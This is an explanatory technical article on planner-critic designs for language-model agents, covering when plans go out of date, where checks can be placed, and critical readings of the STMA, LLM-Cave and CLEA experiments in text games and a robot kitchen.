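# Planner-critic architectures for language-model agents: checking multi-step plans against current observations

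## Why plans go out of date, and where a check can be placed

A planner-critic agent is a computer program that carries out a task with two components. The planner, usually a large language model, writes the agent's actions. The critic, sometimes called a verifier, accepts or rejects an action or a whole plan. It may be another call to a language model, a small trained network or a set of fixed rules. Researchers build these agents for text games, software tools and embodied tasks, in which the agent acts in a physical or simulated place such as a kitchen. They include a critic because a plan of several actions can stop matching the world before the agent finishes it.

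Suppose a household robot has the instruction to put an apple in the fridge. Its camera shows a counter, a fruit bowl with something round in it, and one side of a fridge. From this the planner writes five actions:

1. Go to the counter.
2. Pick up the apple.
3. Go to the fridge.
4. Put the apple on the shelf.
5. Close the fridge door.

If the fridge is closed, action 4 fails because nothing in the plan opens the door. If the bowl holds only pears, everything from action 2 onward is useless. Such actions are outdated, meaning they made sense when the planner wrote them but no longer fit what the agent observes. The usual remedy is replanning: discarding the rest of the plan and writing a new one from the current situation.

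The camera picture is an observation, what the environment shows the agent at one moment. It covers only part of the true state of the kitchen, a condition known as partial observability. An agent in this position needs a belief state, a running summary of what is probably true given everything it has seen and done. Lei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STMA*, which places a critic before each step in a text cooking game, give the standard definition:

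b_i(s) = P(s_i = s | o_1, …, o_i, a_1, …, a_{i−1})

The belief at step i gives the probability that each possible state s is the actual one, given all observations o so far and all earlier actions a. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that the apple is in the bowl, 15% that it is already in the fridge, and 5% that it is somewhere else. If the agent then sees clearly that the bowl holds only pears, the first probability falls to zero and the other two rise to 75% and 25%, so the sensible next action is to look in the fridge.

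Few language-model agents compute probabilistic beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the model rereads a growing text log of actions and observations, and argues that no amount of reasoning over this log recovers what proper probabilistic updating would supply. Lei and colleagues take a middle course by having a language model condense the log into a written summary. People in the field also call this summary a belief, though it contains no probabilities.

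### One action at a time, or several at once

In control engineering, a system runs open loop if it acts without using feedback from the results. A boiler on a timer runs open loop because it heats for an hour whatever the temperature of the house. Adding a thermostat closes the loop, because the boiler then turns on or off according to the measured temperature. A robot that carried out all five apple actions without looking would be running open loop.

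The best-known closed-loop design for language models is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model writes a short piece of reasoning, then an action, then reads the resulting observation before writing more. A step-by-step agent like this makes a new model call for every action. On ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated households, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 unseen games, against 45% for the best prompt without the written reasoning. Both versions saw an observation after every action, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning and is not evidence for feedback. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the reasoning explains the performance, and attributes it instead to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks.

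In single-pass multi-step planning, the model writes several actions in one call, before any of their results is known. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), which uses a version of the apple task, explains that when the model writes action 4, it has the task, the first observation and the text of actions 1 to 3, but not the observations those three actions will produce. When it writes "Put the apple on the shelf", it is therefore guessing that the robot will have reached the counter, that the round thing is an apple, that the gripper will have closed on it, and that the fridge will be open. The planner can write in a branch ("if the door is closed, open it"), but only for problems it foresees.

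The reason to accept these guesses is that every extra call makes the model process the whole history again. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* that making a complete plan, and replanning only after a failed tool call, matched the accuracy of step-by-step planning with between a third and half of the tokens. Their tasks were questions over databases and Wikipedia, which didn't change while the agent worked. They also point out that when a single-pass agent replans, it has the same history to work from as a step-by-step agent would have at that moment, which is also true in a kitchen. The two designs differ in when they use that information, so the choice of what triggers replanning matters a great deal.

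### How small risks add up

If each of n planned steps stays valid with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole plan stays valid with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, a five-step plan stays valid about 77% of the time and a twenty-step plan about 36%.

| Chance that each step stays valid | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
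| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the length at which the success rate drops to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is per-step reliability. For a 50% success rate, this gives about 14 steps at p = 0.95 and about 69 at p = 0.99, so a modest gain in per-step reliability allows a much longer plan.

The formula's stated assumptions are that steps are independent, p is constant, and no error ever gets corrected. All three are doubtful for an agent in a kitchen. Actions 2 and 4, for example, are not independent, because both fail if the apple is not in the bowl. The five-step plan would hold 95% of the time if all its steps depended on one such fact, and 75% of the time if no two steps could ever fail together. The 77% calculated by assuming independence is therefore near the low end of a fairly narrow range.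 For twenty steps, the range runs from zero to 95%, so the formula's 36% is little more than an illustration.

The value of p is not constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a trivial task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied the plan. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Part of the cause was that the models' earlier mistakes stayed in their history. When the experimenters planted errors there, later accuracy fell further, except in models that reason at length before answering. Longer tasks can also lower accuracy on the early steps. In each of four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy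 on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of that drop came from the longer lists in the longer task's prompt, so planning further ahead does not explain all of it.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to planning. They showed twelve models a half-finished tool-use task, including what the tools had returned so far, and asked for the next one, two or three actions. Correctness fell with each added action for every model. Some decline is inevitable, since a three-action answer has three places to go wrong, but the result does show that good feedback on earlier steps doesn't prevent mistakes in predicting later ones.

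A critic is meant to remove the assumption that errors never get corrected. With p = 0.95 and independent steps, an agent completes an average of 4.3 actions of a five-action plan before reaching an invalid one. If a perfect check stopped it there, the agent would discard less than one action per plan on average and lose nothing else. For a twenty-action plan, the average is about 12, so it would discard about eight. This is a reason to keep plans short even when the check is excellent.

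### Four places for a check

A critic can examine the whole plan before the robot moves. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that this lets a system reject a bad plan before doing anything irreversible, provided that a complete plan exists to inspect. A critic reading the five apple actions could detect that none of them opens the fridge, but it could not detect the pears because it works from the same distant view of the bowl as the planner did.

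Checking before each action lets the critic use newer observations. Once the robot is at the counter and can see the bowl up close, the critic can stop "pick up the apple" before the gripper closes on a pear. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies this placement for software agents that run commands and edit files. It separates clean failures, where the system refuses an action or the action has no effect, from silent failures, where the action takes effect but does the wrong thing. Silent failures are the reason to check before acting, because a later check can miss them. For example, a test run after a bad edit will pass if it doesn't cover the damaged part of the file.

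A check after each action compares the actual result with the expected one. It can detect that a gripper closed without grasping anything, which no earlier check could have detected. Zhu and colleagues, whose method works this way, acknowledge that such a check can change what the agent does next but cannot undo an irreversible action. In a kitchen where nothing else is moving, a check after action 2 and a check before action 3 may use the same image, but the first compares it with the expected result of action 2 and the second with action 3. If people are moving around, the agent may need to take a new image before the second check.

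A plan can also go out of date while the robot is moving. The apple can slip from the gripper halfway to the fridge, and if the check runs only when "go to the fridge" ends, the robot finishes a pointless trip. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes code that monitors a running action and, if the action seems stuck, failing or too slow, halts it and replans. A check that runs during a motion has to be faster than the motion, which makes a large language model an awkward choice.

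Designers can combine placements. *Guardian* (2025), a vision-language model that detects robot failures, can run both at the planning step and at the execution of each subtask. But more checks use more resources, and *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats when to check as a decision problem. The value of a check depends on how likely it is to change the plan and on how good the best remaining plan would be without it. Traffic information, for example, loses most of its value if a driver gets it only on entering the jam.

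### What a check tests, and how it errs

A critic can check whether the agent can do the next action now, whether that action still serves the goal, and whether the last action worked. A step can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the fridge is closed, the robot can't put the apple on the shelf inside, even though doing so would serve the goal. If someone else has already put the apple away, the robot can still go to the counter, but it has no reason to. If the gripper missed the apple, the robot can still walk to the fridge, so a critic that tests only whether the next action is possible will let it go there without the apple.

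A check can also test whether the whole remaining plan is feasible, rather than just the next action. Lascarides calls these two kinds of check plan monitoring and action monitoring, respectively, in *Planning and acting in the real world*, a set of Edinburgh lecture slides. Suppose the robot is holding the apple and can now see that the fridge door is shut. Action monitoring approves "go to the fridge" and finds the problem only when the robot arrives, while plan monitoring finds the problem with action 4 immediately.

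Plan monitoring is more than fifty years old. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, a program that carried out plans for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. For each point in a plan, PLANEX1 computed the facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every action, it searched backward from the end of the plan for the latest point whose facts it could prove, and continued from there. In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together. It discovers that two of them already touch and skips that push. Then it finds a door closed. PLANEX1 can no longer prove the facts required at any point in the plan, so it calls the planner, which routes the robot through two other doors. The same logical test therefore checked whether the remaining actions were possible and whether they were still needed.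 However, somebody had to write down the preconditions and effects of every action by hand. A language-model critic doesn't need these descriptions, but its verdicts are judgements rather than proofs.

A critic can pass a bad action or plan (a false acceptance) or stop a good one (a false rejection). Each false rejection adds a planner call and some delay, and the risk recurs at every check. A critic that wrongly stops one good action in ten will interrupt 41% of flawless five-action plans, and the replacement plan may be worse than the one it discarded. The consequences of a false acceptance vary far more. Zhu and colleagues note that a later check may still catch the deviation, in which case the agent has lost a few steps. A later check will not help if the robot has already dropped a jar or a software agent has deleted a file.

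A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many bad actions a critic misses or how many good ones it rejects. Suppose 95% of planned actions are good, and a critic correctly judges 90% of the good actions and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would reject 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. A critic that accepted every action would be 95% accurate on the same set without catching any of the bad ones.

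## STMA: a critic before each step in a text cooking game

STMA (Spatio-Temporal Memory Agent) plans several actions in one model call, and a critic checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Lei and colleagues tested it in TextWorld, a program that generates text games. In their version, the agent starts in a random room of a house and has to cook a meal. It must find the kitchen, read the recipe in a cookbook, collect the ingredients (some may be in other rooms), and prepare them with the right utensils.

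At every step the game describes the current room and lists what the agent is carrying and which actions are possible. The agent replies with a short command such as "go north". It sees only the room it is in, so a pepper in the garden disappears from view once the agent goes indoors. An action can also make the task impossible to finish until the game restarts, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *TALES*, a collection of text-game tests that includes TextWorld's cooking games. This favours checking an action before the agent takes it rather than afterwards.

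### How the agent remembers

STMA's history buffer stores every pair h_i = (o_i, a_i), where o_i is the observation at step i and a_i is the action the agent took. A language model called the summarizer condenses the buffer into the temporal belief b_i^t, a written account of what the agent has done and seen and what it is trying to achieve. The summarizer's prompt requires the direction of every move and every detail of the cookbook, and emphasizes that the agent needs to follow the recipe. These instructions are specific to this game, so a designer would have to rewrite them for a different task.

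STMA tracks locations in a knowledge graph whose nodes are rooms and objects and whose links are the relations between them. A second model call, the relation retriever, extracts triples such as (purple potato, on, bed) from the temporal belief. Before planning, the agent finds the relevant part of the graph by converting its current situation and every node into vectors, keeping the n nodes most similar to the situation, and adding everything within K links of them. A third model call, the relation aggregator, turns the retrieved triples into prose, which is the spatial belief b_i^s. It also draws simple inferences. For example, if the pantry is west of the kitchen and the kitchen is west of the hall, it infers that the pantry is west of the hall.

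The relation retriever works from the summary, not the raw history, so anything the summarizer leaves out is also missing from the map. The planner and the critic then receive the same two beliefs. If the summary puts the pepper in the wrong room, both use the wrong location, and the critic can correct it only if the current observation contradicts it.

### The planner and critic formulas

Lei and colleagues write the planner as a function:

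P(b_i^t, b_i^s, o_i) → (g_i, {â_{i:k}}, k = 1, …, m)

At step i, the planner P takes the temporal belief, the spatial belief and the current observation, and returns a subgoal g_i, such as fetching the pepper, and a sequence of m actions towards it. The k-th action in this sequence is â_{i:k}, where the hat marks an action that is proposed but not yet carried out. The planner is prompted to reason in writing about the consequences of its actions before it answers.

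The critic has this formula:

C(â_j, b_j^t, b_j^s, o_i) → (p_j, f_j)

Here j is the step at which the agent is about to carry out the action â_j. The critic C returns a verdict p_j, which is true or false, and written feedback f_j. It applies four criteria:

- **Temporal consistency.** The action has to fit the history in b_j^t. Chopping a pepper that the agent has already chopped would fail.
- **Spatial feasibility.** The action has to fit the map in b_j^s. Going west would fail if the garden lies to the north.
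- **Alignment with the current observation.** Taking a knife would fail in a room without one.
- **Safety constraints.** The action must not break any safety rule the agent has.

The critic also has to decide whether the action is out of date and whether it serves the planner's subgoal. The formula's inputs don't include the subgoal, so the prompt has to supply it separately. Each call judges only the next action, so this is action monitoring in Lascarides's terms.

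### Which observation the critic sees

The formula contains an oddity. Its beliefs carry the index j, for the moment of the check, but its observation carries the index i, for the moment of planning. A critic built exactly this way would judge the fifth action of a plan against the room the agent was standing in before the first. The third criterion, however, refers to o_j, the observation at the time of the check. The pseudocode in the appendix settles the matter. It runs as follows:

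1. Add the latest record to the history, then rebuild the temporal belief, the graph and the spatial belief.
2. Call the planner for a subgoal and m actions.
3. Call the critic on the next action in the plan.
4. If the critic accepts, carry out the action, receive a new observation and raise the step counter i by one. Return to 3 for the next action, or to 1 if the plan is finished.
5. If the critic rejects, store its feedback, drop the rest of the plan and return to 1.

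The loop ends when the game is over or when i exceeds a limit T. Because i rises after every action, "o_i" in the pseudocode always means the newest observation, so the critic does receive an observation of the current room. But the agent rebuilds its beliefs only in step 1, once per plan. The algorithm therefore combines a fresh observation with old beliefs, which is the reverse of the printed formula.

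This does little harm for most checks, because the current observation includes the agent's inventory and surroundings. It matters when the agent sees something partway through a plan and then moves away from it. Suppose the second action takes the agent through a pantry, where it sees an empty shelf, and the fifth action is to go back there for flour. By then the agent is in another room, so the observation no longer shows the shelf, and the beliefs date from before the agent saw it. The critic therefore has no grounds for rejecting the fifth action.

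The pseudocode is imprecise elsewhere too. Taken literally, it adds only one record to the history per plan, which would lose most of the agent's actions, and it never removes triples from the graph, although Lei and colleagues say that new relations replace outdated ones. The working program presumably avoids both problems.

A more serious gap is that the limit T counts only the actions carried out, not those rejected. If the critic rejected the first action of every new plan, the loop could run forever without the agent acting. The critic's prompt includes an instruction to reject less often, which suggests that earlier versions rejected too much. The instruction should reduce false rejections and probably increase false acceptances, but the experiment measures neither.

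### A trip back to the garden

Lei and colleagues describe a game at the third of their four difficulty levels that shows the whole cycle. The agent starts in the garden, where there is a red bell pepper. It hasn't seen the recipe, so it leaves the pepper and goes to the kitchen. There it opens the cookbook and learns that the meal needs one.

The garden is now out of sight, but the history buffer still holds its description. The summary includes the pepper and the moves that led to the kitchen, and the spatial belief records where the garden is relative to the other rooms. The planner uses these to work out a route back. The critic approves each step until the last, which is wrong. It checks that step against the spatial belief, rejects it before the agent acts on it, and suggests a correction. The agent stores the feedback, rebuilds its beliefs and calls the planner again, and the new plan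 follows the correct path. Reflexion, the strongest of the rival agents, also inferred that it had to return to the garden, but it had no spatial memory and explored an irrelevant room instead.

In a second, easier game, Reflexion spoiled the task by using the wrong cooker on an ingredient. STMA's planner chose the right cooker but ended its plan with a command the game did not allow. The critic rejected that command, and the planner then wrote a valid sequence.

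Both rejected actions were already wrong when the planner wrote them, and Lei and colleagues put such errors down to hallucination or other limits of the model. In the garden game, the critic found the error using the same spatial belief that the planner had used. In the cooker game, it may have had an advantage, since its prompt contains the list of actions possible at that moment, and the planner could not have had that list when it wrote the last step. But a line of ordinary code could check commands against the list and reject most errors of this kind without a language model.

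The games also offer few chances to catch outdated actions. Nothing in a TextWorld kitchen moves unless the agent moves it, so a plan can only go out of date when the agent discovers something it didn't know. In the real kitchen where the related system CLEA worked, a person might take the pepper while the agent is on its way.

### Results on 32 tasks

The experiment used 32 cooking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Harder tasks had more rooms, more ingredients and longer recipes. Lei and colleagues ran STMA on two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, and compared it with three other agents. ReAct works step by step, AdaPlanner revises a plan in response to feedback, and Reflexion, which did best of the three, writes down lessons from failed attempts and uses them in later ones.

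| Agent | Tasks completed with Qwen2.5-72B | Tasks completed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| STMA | 23 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| STMA without the critic | 18 of 32 | not reported |
| STMA without spatial memory | 18 of 32 | not reported |
| STMA without any memory | 0 of 32 | not reported |

With Qwen, STMA completed 23 of 32 tasks (71.9%) and Reflexion completed 13 (40.6%). The headline 31.25% improvement in success is the difference in percentage points; in relative terms, STMA completed 77% more tasks. With GPT-4o, the lead shrinks to four tasks, or 12.5 points, because Reflexion improved with the stronger model and STMA did not. Luck could easily explain the four-task lead but is unlikely to explain the ten-task lead with Qwen.

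Ablations, which removed one component at a time, separate the effects of the critic and the memory. Without the critic, STMA completed five fewer tasks but still beat Reflexion by five. Removing only the spatial memory also reduced the total by five. With no memory at all, the agent never finished a meal, which is unsurprising when the recipe is in one room and an ingredient is in another. The agent therefore needs memory, while the critic accounts for at most about half of STMA's advantage over Reflexion.

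Even that half is uncertain. The evidence is strongest if the critic turned five failures into successes and caused no new failures, raising the total from 18 to 23. But even if the critic made no difference, five changed results would all go in the same direction, for or against it, about one time in 16. The evidence would be weaker if the critic also caused some failures.

The ablation is also hard to interpret because, without the critic, nothing can interrupt a plan, and the agent carries out all m actions before it plans again. The ablation therefore compares a checked plan with an open-loop plan. It shows that using feedback during the plan probably helps, but ReAct also uses such feedback, by making a new decision after each action. STMA still needs to be compared with a step-by-step agent that has the same memory. ReAct is not a substitute because it keeps only a plain history, which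 could by itself explain its lower score.

The list of possible actions also makes these games easier than the standard ones. When Cui and colleagues put such a list into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, its score on TextWorld cooking games rose from 18% to 39%.

Newer models no longer need this much help with games of this type. Cui and colleagues had models play ten TextWorld cooking games one action at a time, with a three-sentence prompt, no critic and no list of possible actions. Of the ten models that did best across the whole test suite, eight scored 100% on the cooking games, so a critic could not have raised their scores. A known solution to these games takes only 13.7 steps on average, though, and Lei's hardest tasks may be longer. Long adventure games written by people are still difficult. GPT-6 Astra had the best score on them after 100 steps, 24.9% of the available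 points, and reached 66.9% after 500. Earlier models would begin a solution they remembered from training and fall into unproductive loops after the first unexpected event. GPT-6 Astra more often recovered and followed the solution to its end, so the planner itself now does some of the work that STMA assigns to a critic.

### Counting the model calls

STMA makes more model calls than a step-by-step agent because its critic runs before every action, even though planning several actions at once is supposed to save calls. For a task of 20 actions, with plans of five and no rejections, STMA calls the planner four times and the critic 20 times, for a total of 24 calls. A step-by-step agent makes 20. Longer plans reduce the difference but can't eliminate it, because n actions in plans of m require n/m + n calls, which is always more than n.

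Planning ahead with a critic can still save money if the critic is cheap enough. Let c be the cost of a critic call divided by the cost of a planner call. Planning ahead saves money only if 1/m + c is less than 1, so with five-step plans (m = 5) a critic call has to cost less than 80% of a planner call. STMA's critic is a large language model that reads the same beliefs as the planner and reasons in writing before it answers. It may write less than the planner, but it is unlikely to be much cheaper. Otani and colleagues measured their savings on an agent that replanned when a tool call failed and had no such critic.

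The memory needs calls too: one each for the summarizer, the relation retriever and the relation aggregator, every time the agent plans.

| Agent, for 20 actions | Planner calls | Critic calls | Memory calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, plain history | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step by step, STMA's memory rebuilt each time | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| STMA, plans of five, no rejections | 4 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
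| STMA without the critic | 4 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

A single rejection adds five calls: the check that failed, three calls to rebuild the memory and one to the planner. The number of calls is a rough measure of computation, since a step-by-step agent rereads a growing history while STMA's critic reads a summary. Still, the table shows that STMA makes fewer than half as many calls as an agent that rebuilt the same memory after every action. It makes fewer calls because it leaves its beliefs unchanged for five actions, so the critic has to work with old beliefs.

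Using a critic and a multi-step plan saves nothing compared with an ordinary step-by-step agent, so they are worthwhile only if they lead to better decisions. Writing out several actions might make the planner look ahead and choose a better first action, or the critic might catch mistakes by giving a second opinion.

There is little evidence that looking ahead helps. STMA has no ablation for it, and a small pilot study of question answering suggests that it can hurt. In *VReAct* (2026), an agent could divide a question into subtasks before starting work. One of the 12 runs that carried out such a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. The planned runs also took 43% more steps. Dividing a budget of 12 steps among four subtasks left three steps for each, too few to repeat a failed search. A wrong answer to an early subtask also spoiled the later ones, and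 the checks missed it because each answer looked acceptable by itself. The runs were grouped after the experiment and the sample is tiny, so the size of the gap means little. When a language-model judge reviewed the plans, it rejected all five it received. The agent then worked without a plan and got the same results as a version with no planner, so the extra calls brought no benefit.

Cui and colleagues found that without a tool for submitting one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 often kept writing after its first command. It invented the game's replies and later treated them as fact. This happened in 478 of the 1,100 responses they examined, and the model's average peak score on matched runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. A planner that writes five actions in one call faces a milder version of the same risk.

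### LLM-Cave: a second opinion on single actions

The effect of a second opinion is easier to see in an experiment with no multi-step plan. *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of Wumpus World, a classic artificial intelligence puzzle in which an agent searches a cave of nine or 16 rooms for gold. Some rooms contain a pit, and one may contain a monster called the Wumpus. Entering either kind of room kills the agent. The agent can't see these dangers from a distance, but it feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the Wumpus, and it can combine several such clues to work out which rooms are safe. It also has one arrow to shoot the Wumpus.

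At each step the planner proposes one action. The critic scores it between 0 and 1 and may suggest an alternative. If the score is above 0.7, the agent carries out the planner's action; otherwise it carries out the critic's alternative. Unlike STMA's critic, which can only make the planner try again, this one can override the planner, and nothing checks its choice. This prevents endless disagreement and keeps each step to two calls, but if the critic wrongly rejects a safe action, it can replace it with a fatal one.

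The planner and critic were the same model with different prompts. Both received the same observation, which listed every breeze and stench detected so far, so the critic had no extra information. The agent carried out each action before anything else happened, so an action could not go out of date. Any benefit from the critic therefore had to come from reading the same clues a second time.

Li and colleagues tested the critic on GPT-4o mini, a small model, with 150 games in each condition.

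| GPT-4o mini | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the agent found the gold | 44.00% | 50.67% |
| Average total reward | 54.31 | 60.25 |
| Average steps per game | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| Games in which the agent killed the Wumpus | 3.33% | 2.00% |
| Time per step | 4.79 s | 10.14 s |
| Tokens per game | 3,258 | 6,256 |
| Cost per step | $0.0029 | $0.0054 |

Successes rose from 66 to 76 out of 150 games with the critic. If the games in the two conditions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 18 better, so the improvement may be real, but there were too few games to establish it. The time per step more than doubled, and tokens and cost nearly doubled.

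It is also uncertain whether the critic was the only change. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the planner that works with a critic also carries forward its written guesses about where the dangers are, which they call Chain of Speculation. The version without a critic used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They report that the guesses helped GPT-4o mini little because its early guesses were often wrong, so the critic is the more likely cause of any gain.

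The experiment didn't test a planner that used the whole doubled budget itself, for instance to reconsider its own answer. Results from the other models give some idea of what better reasoning in the planner can achieve. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, found the gold in 65.33% of games with no critic, and in 78.67% when it carried its guesses forward. Both gains were larger than the one GPT-4o mini got from its critic, though o1-mini took over 30 seconds per step.

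## CLEA: two robots in a real kitchen

In a text game, the player reads exactly what is in each room. A robot in a real kitchen has only camera images, and its software has to work out from them whether a drawer is empty or a fridge is shut. CLEA (Closed-Loop Embodied Agent) is designed for this situation. It is closely related to STMA, and the two systems share a lead author. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used CLEA to control two robots at once.

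### From image to action

In CLEA, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) called the observer describes the objects that matter for the task in each camera image and where they are. A text-only model, the summarizer, condenses these descriptions, the past actions and any error messages into a written belief. The planner, also text-only, uses the belief to pick a subgoal and write a short sequence of actions. As in STMA, the critic checks each action just before a robot carries it out, and if the critic rejects it, the agent returns to the planner.

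The critic is also a vision-language model, and it receives the original image instead of the observer's description. All the models are open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters. In their abstract, Lei and colleagues say the critic makes a probabilistic assessment and triggers replanning above preset thresholds, but the method they describe uses neither probabilities nor thresholds.

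They kept the planner text-only because they considered open vision-language models good at describing images but limited at planning from them. *Look Before You Leap*, a 2023 robotics paper with the same title as the software-agent study mentioned earlier, instead used OpenAI's GPT-4V to plan directly from the image, without a separate detector.

CLEA's planner can use only five skills: open, close, pick up, release and go to. Each is a Python function, and the planner must specify which robot carries it out. Conventional robotics software then recognizes the object, locates the robot and finds a path for the arm.

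### The empty drawer

Lei and colleagues illustrate the critic with a search for medicine. The planner expects the medicine to be in a drawer, but a robot opens the drawer and finds it empty. The remaining actions assume that the medicine is there, so they are now outdated. Before the next action, the critic examines the new image, finds no medicine and rejects the action. It also suggests looking elsewhere, starting with the drawer's other compartments. The planner follows this advice, and the robot completes the task.

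Checking the plan before the robot moved could not have caught this error. The verifier in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), for example, compares the complete plan with the image the planner received. Its prompt lists contradictions to look for, such as opening a drawer that is already open or picking up a milk carton that isn't visible. But the image can't show what is inside a closed drawer.

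The critic also did part of the planner's job by suggesting where to search next. If it had only rejected the plan, the planner would have had to work that out itself.

### Does the critic need the image?

Lei and colleagues say the critic needed the original image to judge accurately, because text descriptions lost details about where objects were, what state they were in and which were hidden behind others. They give no figures for this and report no ablation with a text-only critic. The drawer suggests one way text could fail. The observer reports relevant objects, and an empty drawer contains none, so the observer's description might be the same whether the drawer is empty or out of view.

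Because it uses the image, CLEA's critic is also more independent of the planner than STMA's critic, which relies on the same beliefs as its planner. If CLEA's observer describes a closed fridge as open, the critic can still detect from the image that it is closed. The critic is only partly independent, because it is the same model as the observer and may misread an image in the same way.

Results from other systems give the claim some support. *Guardian* describes the images in writing before it gives a verdict, so a person can trace where a wrong verdict began. In a review of 300 of its answers, 68% to 93% of the mistakes, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description, and the rest came from faulty reasoning about a correct one. Turning an image into words is therefore a weak point, and supplying the images does not remove it, since Guardian had them throughout.

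A description of the scene can work if its designer knows what information the check requires. The method in *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025) turns the current view into a scene graph, a network of objects and their spatial relations, and compares it with graphs from successful demonstrations. It detected failures better than earlier methods on RoboFail, a collection of robot failures.

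Images can even reduce accuracy. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tested a model at diagnosing failed agent runs after they had ended. On 125 runs where the text alone held enough evidence, removing the images raised the model's accuracy at finding the stage that failed from 53% to 63%, but lowered its accuracy at naming the cause from 30% to 25%.

How well a critic reads an image depends heavily on the model. In *PLanAR*, Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that checks images before and after each action, and tested several models on 61 labelled checks from real runs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them correctly, Qwen3-VL-Plus 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 58%. A common mistake was to report that the object was not in the gripper after a successful grasp. With GPT-5.2 in every role except object detection, the robot completed none of 20 sorting trials, which Guo and colleagues blame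 mainly on these false verdicts. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, it completed 16.

Sorting three objects takes six checks, so by the paper's calculation a critic that is right 90% of the time gets all six right in only 53% of trials. This estimate is pessimistic, since a false rejection may only lead to a retry. But if the critic misreads the gripper in the same way every time, retrying will not help.

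### Twelve trials

The test kitchen had a table, a sink, a bin, four closed containers (including a fridge and an oven) and ten objects that the robots could move. One robot had two arms and could drive around. The other had one arm and stayed in place, covering areas that the first could not easily reach.

In the search task, the agent had to find two objects, and seeing an object counted as finding it. In the manipulation task, it had to handle two objects whose locations it knew, though they might be partly hidden. Two integration tasks combined searching and handling. Lei and colleagues ran three trials of each task under varying conditions, for a total of 12.

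The researchers compared CLEA with a baseline in which a vision-language model wrote a complete plan and followed it until the plan ended or an action went wrong. After an error, the model could replan once. They call this baseline open-loop, although it uses that one piece of feedback. They also tested CLEA without its critic. They measured the success rate and an average score, which gives one point for every correct action.

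| CLEA compared with | Gain in success rate | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop baseline | 67.3% | 53.8% (52.8% in the abstract) |
| CLEA without the critic | 42.0% | 26.3% |

Lei and colleagues do not state whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. They are probably percentage points, which would mean that CLEA completed eight more of the 12 trials than the baseline, and five more than the version without a critic. Those differences are 66.7 and 41.7 points, close to the reported 67.3 and 42.0, though no whole number of trials gives the reported figures exactly on either reading. A relative increase of about 67% would mean that the baseline completed six trials and CLEA ten, or that they completed three and five. The baseline is unlikely to have completed six, because it failed every integration trial and often searched too narrowly in the search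 task. CLEA completed most of its trials, so it did not complete only five.

The eight-trial gap can't be attributed to the critic alone, because the baseline also lacked CLEA's memory, its short plans towards subgoals and its freedom to replan more than once. Lei and colleagues suspect that the missing memory explains the baseline's poor searching, since an agent can't easily choose somewhere new to look if it can't recall where it has already looked.

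The ablation removes only the critic and keeps the memory and planner, so the five-trial gap is a fairer measure of the critic's effect. Without the critic, the robots tried to pick up objects that weren't there and to take things out of a closed fridge. But as in STMA's ablation, removing the critic also leaves nothing to interrupt a plan, so the experiment does not show whether a critic is better than replanning after each action.

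If the critic made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least five trials in either direction 4% to 10% of the time, depending on how many trials CLEA completed. For the eight-trial gap, the figure is below 1%. These calculations treat the trials as independent, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or an operator, as trials in a single kitchen do. The 12 trials are therefore good evidence that the whole system beat this baseline in this kitchen, but weaker evidence that the critic helped.

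They reveal little about the size of the benefit. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each system, according to *Physical AI*. Few robotics experiments run nearly that many. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number between 10 and 60. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands reported how many trials a success rate was based on.

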